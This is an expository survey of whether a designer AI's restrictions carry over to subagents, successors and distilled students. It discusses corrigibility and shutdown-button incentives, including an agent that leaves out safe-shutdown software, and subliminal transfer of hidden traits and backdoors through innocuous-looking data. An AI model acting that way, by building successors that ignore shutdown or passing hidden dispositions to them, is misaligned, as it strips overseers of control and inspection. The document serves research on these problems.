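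The loophole exists because the penalty refers to one specific agent. One obvious fix is to penalize all changes to the world, compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This would include changes made by a subagent, but the agent would have to predict what the subagent will do, and the developers would have to define what counts as a change. The other obvious fix is to count a subagent's power as the agent's own. That requires a definition of a subagent that covers a robot and a script left running on a rented server, but doesn't cover every thermostat.

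### Shutdown behaviour in new systems

A designer could in principle care about the safety of what it builds. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to specify an agent that does. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, and their definition allows it to create new agents only if those are corrigible as well. To make the problem precise, they considered an agent with a shutdown button and listed five requirements:

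1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements. They rejected adding penalties for undesirable acts, such as building agents without shutdown buttons, because an agent that still gains from such acts has a reason to look for versions that the penalty's wording doesn't cover.

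They examined a more promising method called utility indifference, based on a technique of Armstrong's. The agent has a normal score, U_N, and a shutdown score, U_S, which is high if everything stops safely. It acts once, learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. If nobody presses the button, it receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction f, which depends on its first action a:

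f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction makes the agent expect the same total utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, which removes the simple incentive to influence whether it is pressed. But it also removes any reason for the agent to care how well shutdown would go.

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It can write software that brings the machinery to a safe halt when someone presses the button, or leave that feature out. Suppose that leaving it out gives a normal score of 100 and a shutdown score of −1,000. Including it costs a little programming time, so the normal score is 99.9, but the shutdown score is +10. The corrections are then

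without the feature: f = 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100
with the feature: f = 99.9 − 10 = 89.9

If someone presses the button, the agent receives −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 if it left the feature out and 10 + 89.9 = 99.9 if it included it. Each total is the same if nobody presses the button. The agent therefore leaves the feature out, and would do so no matter how bad the resulting shutdown was.

Theorem 6 of the paper proves this in general. If one action is better than another by any amount ε > 0 on the normal score, the agent prefers it, no matter how much worse it is on the shutdown score. The agent therefore won't give up any of its normal score to make its successors obey shutdown commands. Its successors may still obey, because if building in obedience doesn't lower the normal score, the agent is indifferent and may build it in by chance.

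The method fails because it meets the demand that, before the button is pressed, the agent behave exactly like one that pursues only the normal goal. Such an agent wouldn't spend anything on shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore see a tension between requirements 4 and 5. An agent that preserved shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They mention that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the failure with successors, but leads the agent to act as if it held false beliefs and so to take bad gambles.

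Arbital's *Utility indifference* also lists shutdown behaviour in subagents and successors as one of the method's goals. Some later work leaves this goal out. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, for example, defines the shutdown problem by three conditions: the agent shuts down on command, doesn't try to cause or prevent the command, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent could meet all three conditions as worded and still leave everything it had built running.

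### Agents that must prove their successors trustworthy

The agents described so far give too little weight to the safety of what they build. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent with the opposite tendency, which builds a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be acceptable. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, the name refers to an agent creating a similar or slightly better version of itself, which does the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

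Suppose the parent and the successor both reason in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that includes arithmetic. The successor acts only when it has proved in T that the action is acceptable. The parent can't list the successor's actions in advance, so it has to argue generally that any action the successor takes will have been proved acceptable in T and will therefore be acceptable. The step from "proved acceptable" to "acceptable" relies on the principle that whatever T proves is true, and the parent has to establish that principle within T.

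Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. If T proved this implication for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The parent can therefore take the last step only for actions that it could prove acceptable without the successor's help. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle.

A parent can approve a successor that reasons in a system T if the parent uses a stronger system, T₁, made of T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. It can't approve a successor that reasons in T₁, so each generation is a weaker reasoner than its parent. A parent with 100 such axioms, each added to the previous system and stating that whatever that system proves is true, can approve a successor with 99, which can approve one with 98, and so on until none are left.

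This result is somewhat reassuring about unrestricted successors, because a designer bound by such a rule couldn't release a stronger reasoner than itself. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff saw the obstacle as a defect, since a safe agent should be able to build a safe and equally capable successor. The protection also depends entirely on the demand for proof, so a designer that accepts good test results instead has neither the protection nor the obstacle.

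*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version when it has the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once.

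Demski and colleagues' theorem for that version assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's score depends only on the behaviour it produces. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. The two have the same score, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles every future action in one calculation has no later decision-maker to trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for results that still hold when the parent can't predict what its successor will do.

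An agent that chooses each action separately is more realistic but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press was red with probability q, the expected value in dollars is 5q for red and 10(1 − q) for green, so it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. It would gain by rewriting itself to coordinate better. To rule this out, Demski and colleagues made the "bold and unjustifiable" assumption, in their words, that there were no coordination failures, and then looked for more realistic replacements. They describe all their theorems as mathematical sketches.

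One of the later theorems assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens that assumption. An agent that makes errors about its own future choices may prefer to modify itself, but the strength of that preference is at most the sum of the errors. For example, if the errors at three points in the argument are at most 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005, the preference is at most 0.035. For an agent that learns in a suitable way, the average error shrinks towards zero. One version of the result still assumes something about how the agent's choices in different situations depend on one another, and another version replaces this assumption with a requirement that the agent explore.

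These theorems are the best formal evidence that properties can last through self-modification. But an agent with no strict preference for modifying itself may still be indifferent to doing so, as with the satisficer whose own plan already meets its threshold. The formalism also describes a self-modification as a fixed list of changes, each pairing a situation with a new action. A designer that trains a learner on new data cannot write that list, because it doesn't know what the learner will do.

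### Which results apply to limits on knowledge

Apart from the circuit result, most of this theory concerns what agents prefer, and a restriction on knowledge isn't a preference. A designer that can't model people has no preference about whether its successor does. Suppose it compares two blueprints for a chemistry system, one for a specialist and one for a general learner that also reads web text and scores 0.001 higher. It picks the general learner for the same reason that the agent in Theorem 6 leaves out the shutdown feature, except that a correction term cancels that agent's concern about shutdown, while this designer has no concern about modeling people in the first place. Writing the restriction into the designer's goals could give it one, but it would need some concept of a person to apply the restriction.

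A goal-directed designer may even have a mild reason to prefer a successor that knows more. If e is a piece of evidence that the successor might see before it chooses an action a, then

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ E[U | a, e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) E[U | a, e]

The left side is the successor's expected score if it sees the evidence before choosing, and the right side is its expected score if it doesn't. The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1967. For example, a designer of bus timetables may have no idea which of two timetables passengers would prefer. If a correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a successor that knows no more than the designer would score 0.5 on average, while one that had read the passengers' letters could score 1. The inequality has the same form as Armstrong's, and similar conditions apply: getting the evidence must not lower the score, the successor must share the designer's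 goal, and nobody may penalize it for knowing more.

The minimal-circuits argument transfers more directly. A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so any other property of a policy could take its place. Hubinger agreed, but said he would be much less confident of the assumptions in other settings. If the property is "contains a model of people", the proof shows that a smallest circuit can produce a policy with such a model whenever its search produces one on some task. The search could plausibly do so if one of the tasks is to predict what shoppers will buy, but this is much less plausible in STEM AI, where the inner search would have no data about people.

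The rule "This system must not model people" applies to only one system, just as the penalty on power in impact measures applies to only one agent, so it does not cover any machine that the system builds. The rule "No system trained from this one's designs may model people" does cover the successor, but enforcing it requires someone who can recognize a model of a person.

The Löbian obstacle gives almost no protection here, because the successor in that result is weaker only in having fewer axioms for proving things. It could still have read the entire web, and an agent with 99 stacked axioms might know far more about people than its parent with 100. Demski and colleagues also think it generally implausible that a desirable property would persist without support from the rest of an agent's design. Little else in a goal-directed agent would keep it ignorant of people.

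Some useful proofs are still possible, because the obstacle arises when a parent needs to rely on its successor's reasoning. Proving where the successor's training data came from doesn't require this. If a short program generated every training example from the rules of arithmetic, the parent could in principle prove that from the program's code, without needing to know what a person is.

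## Learning methods and data made by programs that know nothing about people

The formal results allow a designer to build an unrestricted successor, but they don't show that a designer that knows nothing about people could produce anything useful. For about a decade, machine-learning engineers have been gathering evidence on this by using small programs with no representation of people to produce architectures, training rules and training data. They have put some of the results into systems that learn from human language or predict human behaviour.

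### Architectures

The search in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google, set the pattern for later ones. In its basic version it designed networks to classify small photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10, by repeating four steps:

1. *Propose.* The controller writes a string of choices. For each layer it picks the height and width of the filters (small windows that slide across the image) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64.
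2. *Train.* The resulting child network trains on 45,000 photographs, going through the whole set 50 times.
3. *Score.* The child classifies 5,000 other photographs. The score R is the cube of its best accuracy over the last five passes.
4. *Update.* The controller's weights shift to make the choices behind an above-average score more likely, and those behind a below-average score less likely.

The update in the last step is

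θ ← θ + η(R − b)∇log P(a)

where θ stands for the controller's weights, P(a) for the probability that the controller gave to the string a, b for a running average of earlier scores, and η for the step size. Suppose b is 0.80. A child with 95 per cent accuracy scores 0.95³ = 0.857, so R − b is positive and the controller becomes more likely to write similar strings. A child with 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.729, and similar strings become less likely.

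The controller is a network with two layers of 35 units each. It starts with random weights and receives only the scores, never a photograph. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 children in all, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. After they enlarged it by hand, their best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 3.74 per cent for the best human design of a similar type. Another human design had an error rate of 3.46 per cent, using a parameter-saving technique that Zoph and Le did not use.

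Zoph and Le also ran the search on language, where the controller designed a recurrent cell, the small calculation that some networks repeat at every word. The search tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells and scored each by how well it predicted newspaper text. The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, 3.6 lower than the previous best. Zoph and Le then put it into Google's translation system in place of the standard cell, without retuning the system's other settings. Translation quality rose by 0.5 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

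As with Primer, English text influenced the search indirectly through the scores, but the translation result shows that the cell was useful beyond the text collection used to find it.

According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, this work used 800 processors for two weeks and started the modern revival of architecture search. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) replaced the controller with evolution. Its program kept a population of designs, made random changes to good ones and discarded bad ones. The program started with the Transformer, the attention-based design behind most current language models, in its population and scored candidates on English-to-German translation. To save computation, it gave more training only to candidates that did well early. At one size, the winning design matched the original Transformer's translation quality with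 37.6 per cent fewer parameters.

A program with no concept of a person arranged the layers in this design, which Google later used in Meena, a chatbot it trained on public social-media conversations.

*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) put the cost of the search at up to $150,000, and described another search that cost about $1,250 per run and gave slightly better results in three of four comparisons. Later work on architecture search for translation includes *A Transformer-based Neural Architecture Search Method* (2025), which varied how the attention layers compute their outputs.

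*Primer* used evolution with much smaller building blocks, such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. So and colleagues found that 78 per cent of random programs as long as the Transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. They therefore started the search from copies of the Transformer.

Most of Primer's advantage came from two changes. A standard Transformer passes many of its internal numbers through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Primer squares the result, so 3 becomes 9 and −3 becomes 0. Primer also adds a step to the attention layers that mixes the numbers at each position with those at the two positions before it. Neither change refers to people or language, but both reduce the computation needed to train a network on human text.

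At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer used a third of the computation of an ordinary Transformer to reach the same average score on 27 language tasks. It did better on five of them, worse on one and about the same on the rest. So and colleagues reported a 4.2-fold saving in computation at about 500 million parameters, but this fell to twofold against a Transformer that already had several improvements designed by people. In another type of language model, which fills in missing words, Primer did no better than that improved Transformer. The researchers also had to identify and set aside some useless steps that the search left in the program, such as multiplying by −1.12.

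### Training recipes

In architecture searches, people design the learning procedure. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search for the procedure as well. The search started from empty programs, changed them at random, and periodically kept the ones that performed best. In the first experiment, neural networks with random weights supplied the correct answers, so there were no human labels to learn from. The search still found neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard training method.

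The search then turned to programs that tell apart pairs of image categories from CIFAR-10. The programs acquired different features depending on the task. When a network was likely to memorize its examples, the program gained a step similar to dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. When the task required faster learning, the program reduced the step size η as training went on.

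People had already invented these techniques, and the tasks were tiny. People had also picked the mathematical operations the search used. Even so, the first experiment is the clearest case of a general learning method emerging from a process whose data contained almost no information about people.

The Lion optimizer came from a similar search, but it has had practical uses. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) explains that Lion blends the current slope of the loss with an average of earlier slopes, and then keeps only the sign of the result. Apart from an optional term that shrinks the weights, the rule is

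w ← w − η · sign(βm + (1 − β)g)

where g is the current slope for a weight w, m is the running average of earlier slopes, and β is the share given to that average. Suppose β is 0.9 and m is 0.5. If g is −0.2, the blend is 0.45 − 0.02 = 0.43, so the weight goes down by η. If g is −10, the blend is 0.45 − 1 = −0.55, so the weight goes up by η. The size of the step is the same in both cases. Lion needs less memory than Adam, the usual optimizer, because it doesn't keep a second running average of squared slopes.

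*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* reports that Lion raised the accuracy of one type of image classifier by up to 2 per cent and cut the computation needed to train on a large image collection by up to five times. In language modelling, it performed about as well as Adam or better. The paper also identifies cases where the gains were small or not statistically significant.

Google used Lion to train the model that predicts whether people will click on its search advertisements. That model is a narrow human model, since it predicts what people do. Lion, the rule that adjusts the model's weights, contains only slopes, averages and signs.

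*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, points out that Lion is short enough for people to read and analyse. This makes the optimizer easier to check, but people can't tell from reading it what a model trained with it will learn. The review also treats it as an open question whether rules found on small tasks will work for full-scale language models. That depends on how well the small tasks reproduce the conditions of large-scale training, so each discovered rule needs testing at several sizes.

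The most ambitious search for a training rule concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In most standard methods, the agent predicts its future reward and uses the prediction to improve its choices. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) let a program work out both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, scaled up this approach.

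*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* describes a method that runs a population of agents in many environments and uses their combined experience to improve the learning rule. One version of the rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari video games. A summary of the article, *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives its score on those games as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier rule designed by people. On the usual scale for these games, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The score is an interquartile mean, the average after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

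Disco57 also worked on games that had played no part in its development, including the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack, and ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Another version, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and performed better. A restricted designer's learning method is much more useful if it works on problems that the designer has never encountered.

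Oh and colleagues found that the rule had agents predict quantities that nobody had specified, including signs of an upcoming large reward and of how undecided the agent would soon be. The rule is itself a neural network, so people can't read it as they can Lion's formula. A restricted system might hand over a component like this, and inspectors would find it harder to tell what it does.

The agents in these experiments learned to play games, which people had designed but which contained little evidence about people. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, but success in games doesn't establish that this rule would help there. It is also hard to say which method of searching for such rules is best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained of a severe lack of comparisons between the methods.

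### Datasets

A program can also supply training data without doing any search. Researchers use a simple generator to produce strings of symbols, train a language model on them briefly, and then train the same model on human text. The first phase is often called pre-pretraining.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) generated strings of brackets. In the most useful language they tested, every opening bracket is closed later, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 500 steps on these strings and then on web text, reached the same loss as one trained on web text alone, using 33 per cent fewer tokens. (A token is a word or piece of a word, or here a single bracket.) In tests on a smaller model, training first on random strings made the later loss worse, so the structure of the bracket data mattered. Training on brackets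 for too long also did harm.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of generators. One prints a list of symbols and then the same list without repeats. Another simulates adding items to a stack and removing them, and the model must work out what is left. Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters improved when they trained first on generated data amounting to 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the total. After such a first phase, a model could reach the same loss with 55 per cent of the ordinary text, 67 per cent of the computer code or 86 per cent of the mathematics it would otherwise need.

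Jiang and colleagues also looked for the source of the benefit. Small models that had first trained on brackets improved from 10 to 98 per cent accuracy at finding one value among 30 labelled values. The benefits on such exercises disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each generated string.

The cellular automata that Lee used have even less connection with language. Each example starts with a 12 × 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. At each step, a small network with random weights sets each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. Since every example uses a different random network, the language model can predict the next grid well only by inferring the rule from earlier grids. Lee used gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, to discard examples that were too repetitive.

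Models trained first on 164 million tokens of this material reached a given level of performance on human text up to 1.6 times faster. This first phase also worked better than one using 1.6 billion tokens of human text. If that result held generally, a restricted designer's data could improve a language model more than a larger amount of human writing.

Three studies from August to October 2026 give reason for caution. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) trained models on bracket languages before training on six European languages, with three runs of each set-up. Often the brackets helped in some runs but not in others that differed only in their random starting point. The results for English were more consistent, with the smallest models gaining in all three runs in seven of the eight set-ups.

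*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports a more basic problem with the cellular-automata result. The researchers first reproduced a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity. When they then reduced the scale of the random numbers that initially represent tokens from 1 to 0.02, the model trained without the synthetic phase improved by 9 per cent and the difference between the two methods disappeared. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from compensating for poorly chosen starting values.

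They also held the total computation fixed, so training on generated data meant training less on human text. Using generated data never gave a lower loss than using only human text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens many times. When they added generated data without reducing the training on text, it helped models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens.

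Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a more favourable conclusion with models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They tested the bracket language with 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, and nine of these gained at least 0.6 points on an average of ten benchmarks. At 3 billion parameters, training on the bracket language first saved at least 21 billion tokens.

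These findings don't directly contradict each other, because Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark performance, whereas the main results in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* concern prediction error. Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran most set-ups only once and did not vary the starting weights, which had determined the result in the cellular-automata test. There is therefore good evidence for the saving when human text is scarce, but it is still unclear whether the saving holds when text is plentiful.

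The same experiments also suggest what the model learns from the generated data. Hu and colleagues thought that brackets prepared the model for grammar, since sentences contain nested phrases, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent link with grammar. The gains came from generated tasks that made the model better at retrieving something from much earlier in a text. These gains disappeared when the researchers removed web pages from the later training data.

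A generated dataset therefore seems to give a model a general skill that it can then apply to human writing. In Lee's experiments, all the model's knowledge of people came from the text phase. The model even had to learn its representations of words from scratch in that phase, because the researchers had kept only its middle layers and replaced the input and output layers.

### What people supplied

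People did much of the design in all of these experiments. They defined the search spaces, ran the training, and chose which results to keep. The search by So and colleagues had to begin with a Transformer because random programs rarely worked. Hu and colleagues chose bracket languages because linguists had used them to describe sentence structure. Lee adjusted the complexity of the cellular automata to suit code, mathematics or web text.

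Human researchers did supply some of these programs with knowledge of people, through the scores. Zoph and Le's language search, the Evolved Transformer and Primer all used scores from human text. But much of what researchers supplied was engineering knowledge, such as the Transformer's design or which mathematical operations make good building blocks. A system trained on computer science could know these things without having a model of people. Some useful scores also came from sources other than human text, such as the random networks in AutoML-Zero, the games behind Disco57, and the meaningless symbols that guided Composer's search.

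The gains are also too small to show that a restricted designer would be dangerous. Halving the computation is valuable, but a company could get the same model by paying for twice as much computation. None of these components made it possible for the first time to train a system that models people.

None of these programs is a general reasoner, either. Each produces one type of object in a format that people have fixed, and it can't decide to build a different system or start a training run outside the experiment. The engineers deliberately put the components into human-modelling systems. These cases therefore resemble the one in which people train a restricted system's design on the web, and they provide no evidence about a designer that builds a successor on its own initiative. Newer systems such as AlphaEvolve use a language model to propose changes, which makes them more capable, but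 language models are trained on human text and so aren't restricted in the relevant sense.

Google's click-prediction model shows that a system can learn to predict people's behavior using a training rule that came from a program with no model of people.

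## What models inherit from the models that teach them

The searches behind Primer and Lion could pass on little besides a design, because the search programs contained almost no knowledge. A language model has preferences, skills and gaps in its knowledge, and a model that learns from it might acquire any of them. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher does part of a designer's job by supplying training data, while people choose the architecture and run the training. Whether the student ends up with the teacher's gaps depends mostly on its initial weights and on what else it is trained on.

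### A student trained on its teacher's data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers give the teacher a hidden instruction to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
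3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student starts as a copy of the model used as the teacher, and after training it names cats more often. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They also found it for four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists and found the effect for several more animals, but not for dolphins. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training and in up to 50.4 per cent afterwards.

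*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites experiments in which the same process also gave students backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and the ability to predict the outputs of a network with random weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize the explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave, which relies on teacher and student having the same starting weights. In a simplified version, a little training on the preference changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Its outputs on any prompt, including a list of numbers, then change by roughly JΔ, where J records how much each output moves when each weight moves. A student that starts from the original weights and learns to copy those outputs takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

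Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher whenever the preference changes the numbers. Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), and the teacher's training raised only the first weight, by 0.1. The output rises by 0.1, and the student's step is proportional to (0.1, 0.2), so its first weight goes up, as the teacher's did. The argument doesn't work for a student with different starting weights, because the same change in weights would affect its output differently.

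In this example, training also changes the student's second weight, which the teacher's training did not change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), whose experiments included 30 colour preferences in Qwen, found that a teacher's trait could strengthen a different trait in the student, sometimes more than it strengthened the same one. Side effects like the one in this example might help explain that result. So developers could check a designer's traits and still be surprised by its successor's.

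### How much the shared starting point matters

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested the explanation by training Qwen on number lists from OLMo, an unrelated language model, and OLMo on lists from Qwen. The preferences did not transfer. The share of Qwen's answers that named tigers fell from 8.4 to 2.6 per cent after it was trained on lists from an OLMo model with a preference for tigers. The largest increase in either direction was in the share of OLMo's answers that named dogs, which rose from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent.

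Tang and colleagues found that a little of a teacher's preference passes to its students. They trained tens of thousands of small student models, mostly from the Pythia family, whose members differ in controlled ways. They then counted the students whose preference was stronger than that of every comparison student taught by a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
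|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and different order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The result in the last row is weak but unlikely to be luck. The row covers 774 students, and chance would produce more than 229 only about one time in 20.

Part of the signal may simply be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies. In Pythia, this kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer between copies of the same model. In OLMo, it kept only 5 to 36 per cent, so more of the signal there must have been in how numbers followed one another or depended on the prompt.

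Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They trace it to LoRA, a cheap way of training that leaves a layer's table of weights W₀ alone and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two thin tables, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. Qwen's preference for wolves reached 50.4 per cent at rank 32, but only 1.0 per cent at rank 2 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

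How often a student model mentioned wolves also depended on the text around the question. One Qwen student was trained with an opening line that introduced it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers when that line came before the question, and in 0.9 per cent when the line introduced it as Qwen.

LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia. But a channel this sensitive to settings would be an unreliable way for a designer to shape its successor on purpose. Accidental transfer is the greater concern, because nobody would be looking for it and a person reading the number lists would find nothing wrong.

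A teacher model may pass on its traits without writing any of the student's training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, each scored by a judge model, still picked up the judge's hidden trait. Tang and colleagues used a richer signal than a score, giving the student the teacher's probabilities for every next word in text the student had written. A few hundred different texts, reused many times, produced about 90 per cent as much transfer as 20,000 texts. A restricted system that only grades its successor's work could therefore pass on some of its dispositions.

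The teacher couldn't pass on knowledge of cats through number lists. The student had already learned about cats from text before the experiment, and the lists changed only how often it chose cats. For the same reason, number lists from a teacher with no knowledge of people would be unlikely to erase what a student has learned about people from text.

### A fresh student of a model that has unlearned something

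Subliminal learning is strongest when the student starts as a copy of the teacher. A student that starts with random weights is a better test of whether a student can inherit a gap in knowledge, because all of its knowledge must come from its training.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) created the gap by unlearning, which trains a finished model to stop showing some knowledge it had acquired. They tried to remove Korean from a small model (100 million parameters) trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, and multiplication and division from another small model (300 million parameters) that could also add and subtract.

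The researchers first tried an idealized kind of unlearning. For each case, they trained a second model without the unwanted material, then trained the original to imitate it until the two gave almost identical outputs. With a little retraining on Korean or multiplication, the original regained its old ability much faster than the second model learned it. A network that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the second model in the same way learned the ability about as slowly as the second model did.

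Two models can behave alike even though one could regain a missing skill with much less training. That model still has the skill in its weights, although the skill no longer affects its outputs. A newly initialized student trained only on those outputs doesn't inherit the skill.

Lee and colleagues then used ordinary unlearning methods, which don't require a second model that never saw the material. One of these trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers on the unwanted subject. Accuracy fell from 86.75 to 1.25 per cent on multiplication and division, and from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent on addition and subtraction. They trained fresh students on the outputs of these teachers, then tried to restore the missing ability with 500 steps of retraining, using about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic. They tried ten step sizes and judged each model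 by its fastest recovery.

Teacher models that had unlearned a subject relearned it quickly. Their students inherited the gap in knowledge but took far longer to fill it, in some cases about as long as models that had never trained on the subject.

This is the clearest case of inheritance in any of these experiments, but it depends on the training objective. Half of the language student's training text was Korean. The student did not learn Korean from it because the loss rewarded matching the teacher's predictions, which were almost uninformative on Korean text. If the researchers had rewarded the student for predicting the real next word in the same documents, it would have learned Korean, as the original model did. In terms of the information argument, the other data E contained plenty of Korean, but the training recipe R kept the student from using it. A builder could undo the inheritance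 by changing one line of the recipe, without changing the data.

A student also inherits gaps that nobody intended. *DUET* (2026) describes distillation from a teacher that had unlearned too aggressively and lost much of its general knowledge. The student reproduced that damage, and the unlearning was also ineffective. Lee and colleagues had a milder version of the problem with one of their arithmetic teachers, which kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division right. Its student resisted relearning less well than the other students.

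Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They mixed its weights with random noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × noise

An α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and with β = 1 an α of 1 replaces its weights with random ones. The repair step then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. More damage made the missing ability harder to restore but took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method made the ability as hard to restore as it was in a model that had never seen the unwanted data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to train such a model.

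The gains were less clear when Lee and colleagues tested the removal of knowledge related to biological weapons and hacking from Google's Gemma 2, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. Here they damaged the model by shrinking its weights by a quarter, without adding noise. The method slowed relearning, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88 per cent on average. The researchers suspect the repair was too brief, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training.

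### A student stronger than its teacher

A restricted designer might supply labels for a successor that already knows a great deal. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the closest experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), though they were studying a different problem, how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the people.

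Burns and colleagues trained a small model on a task with correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only imitated its teacher, errors included, would have a PGR of 0.

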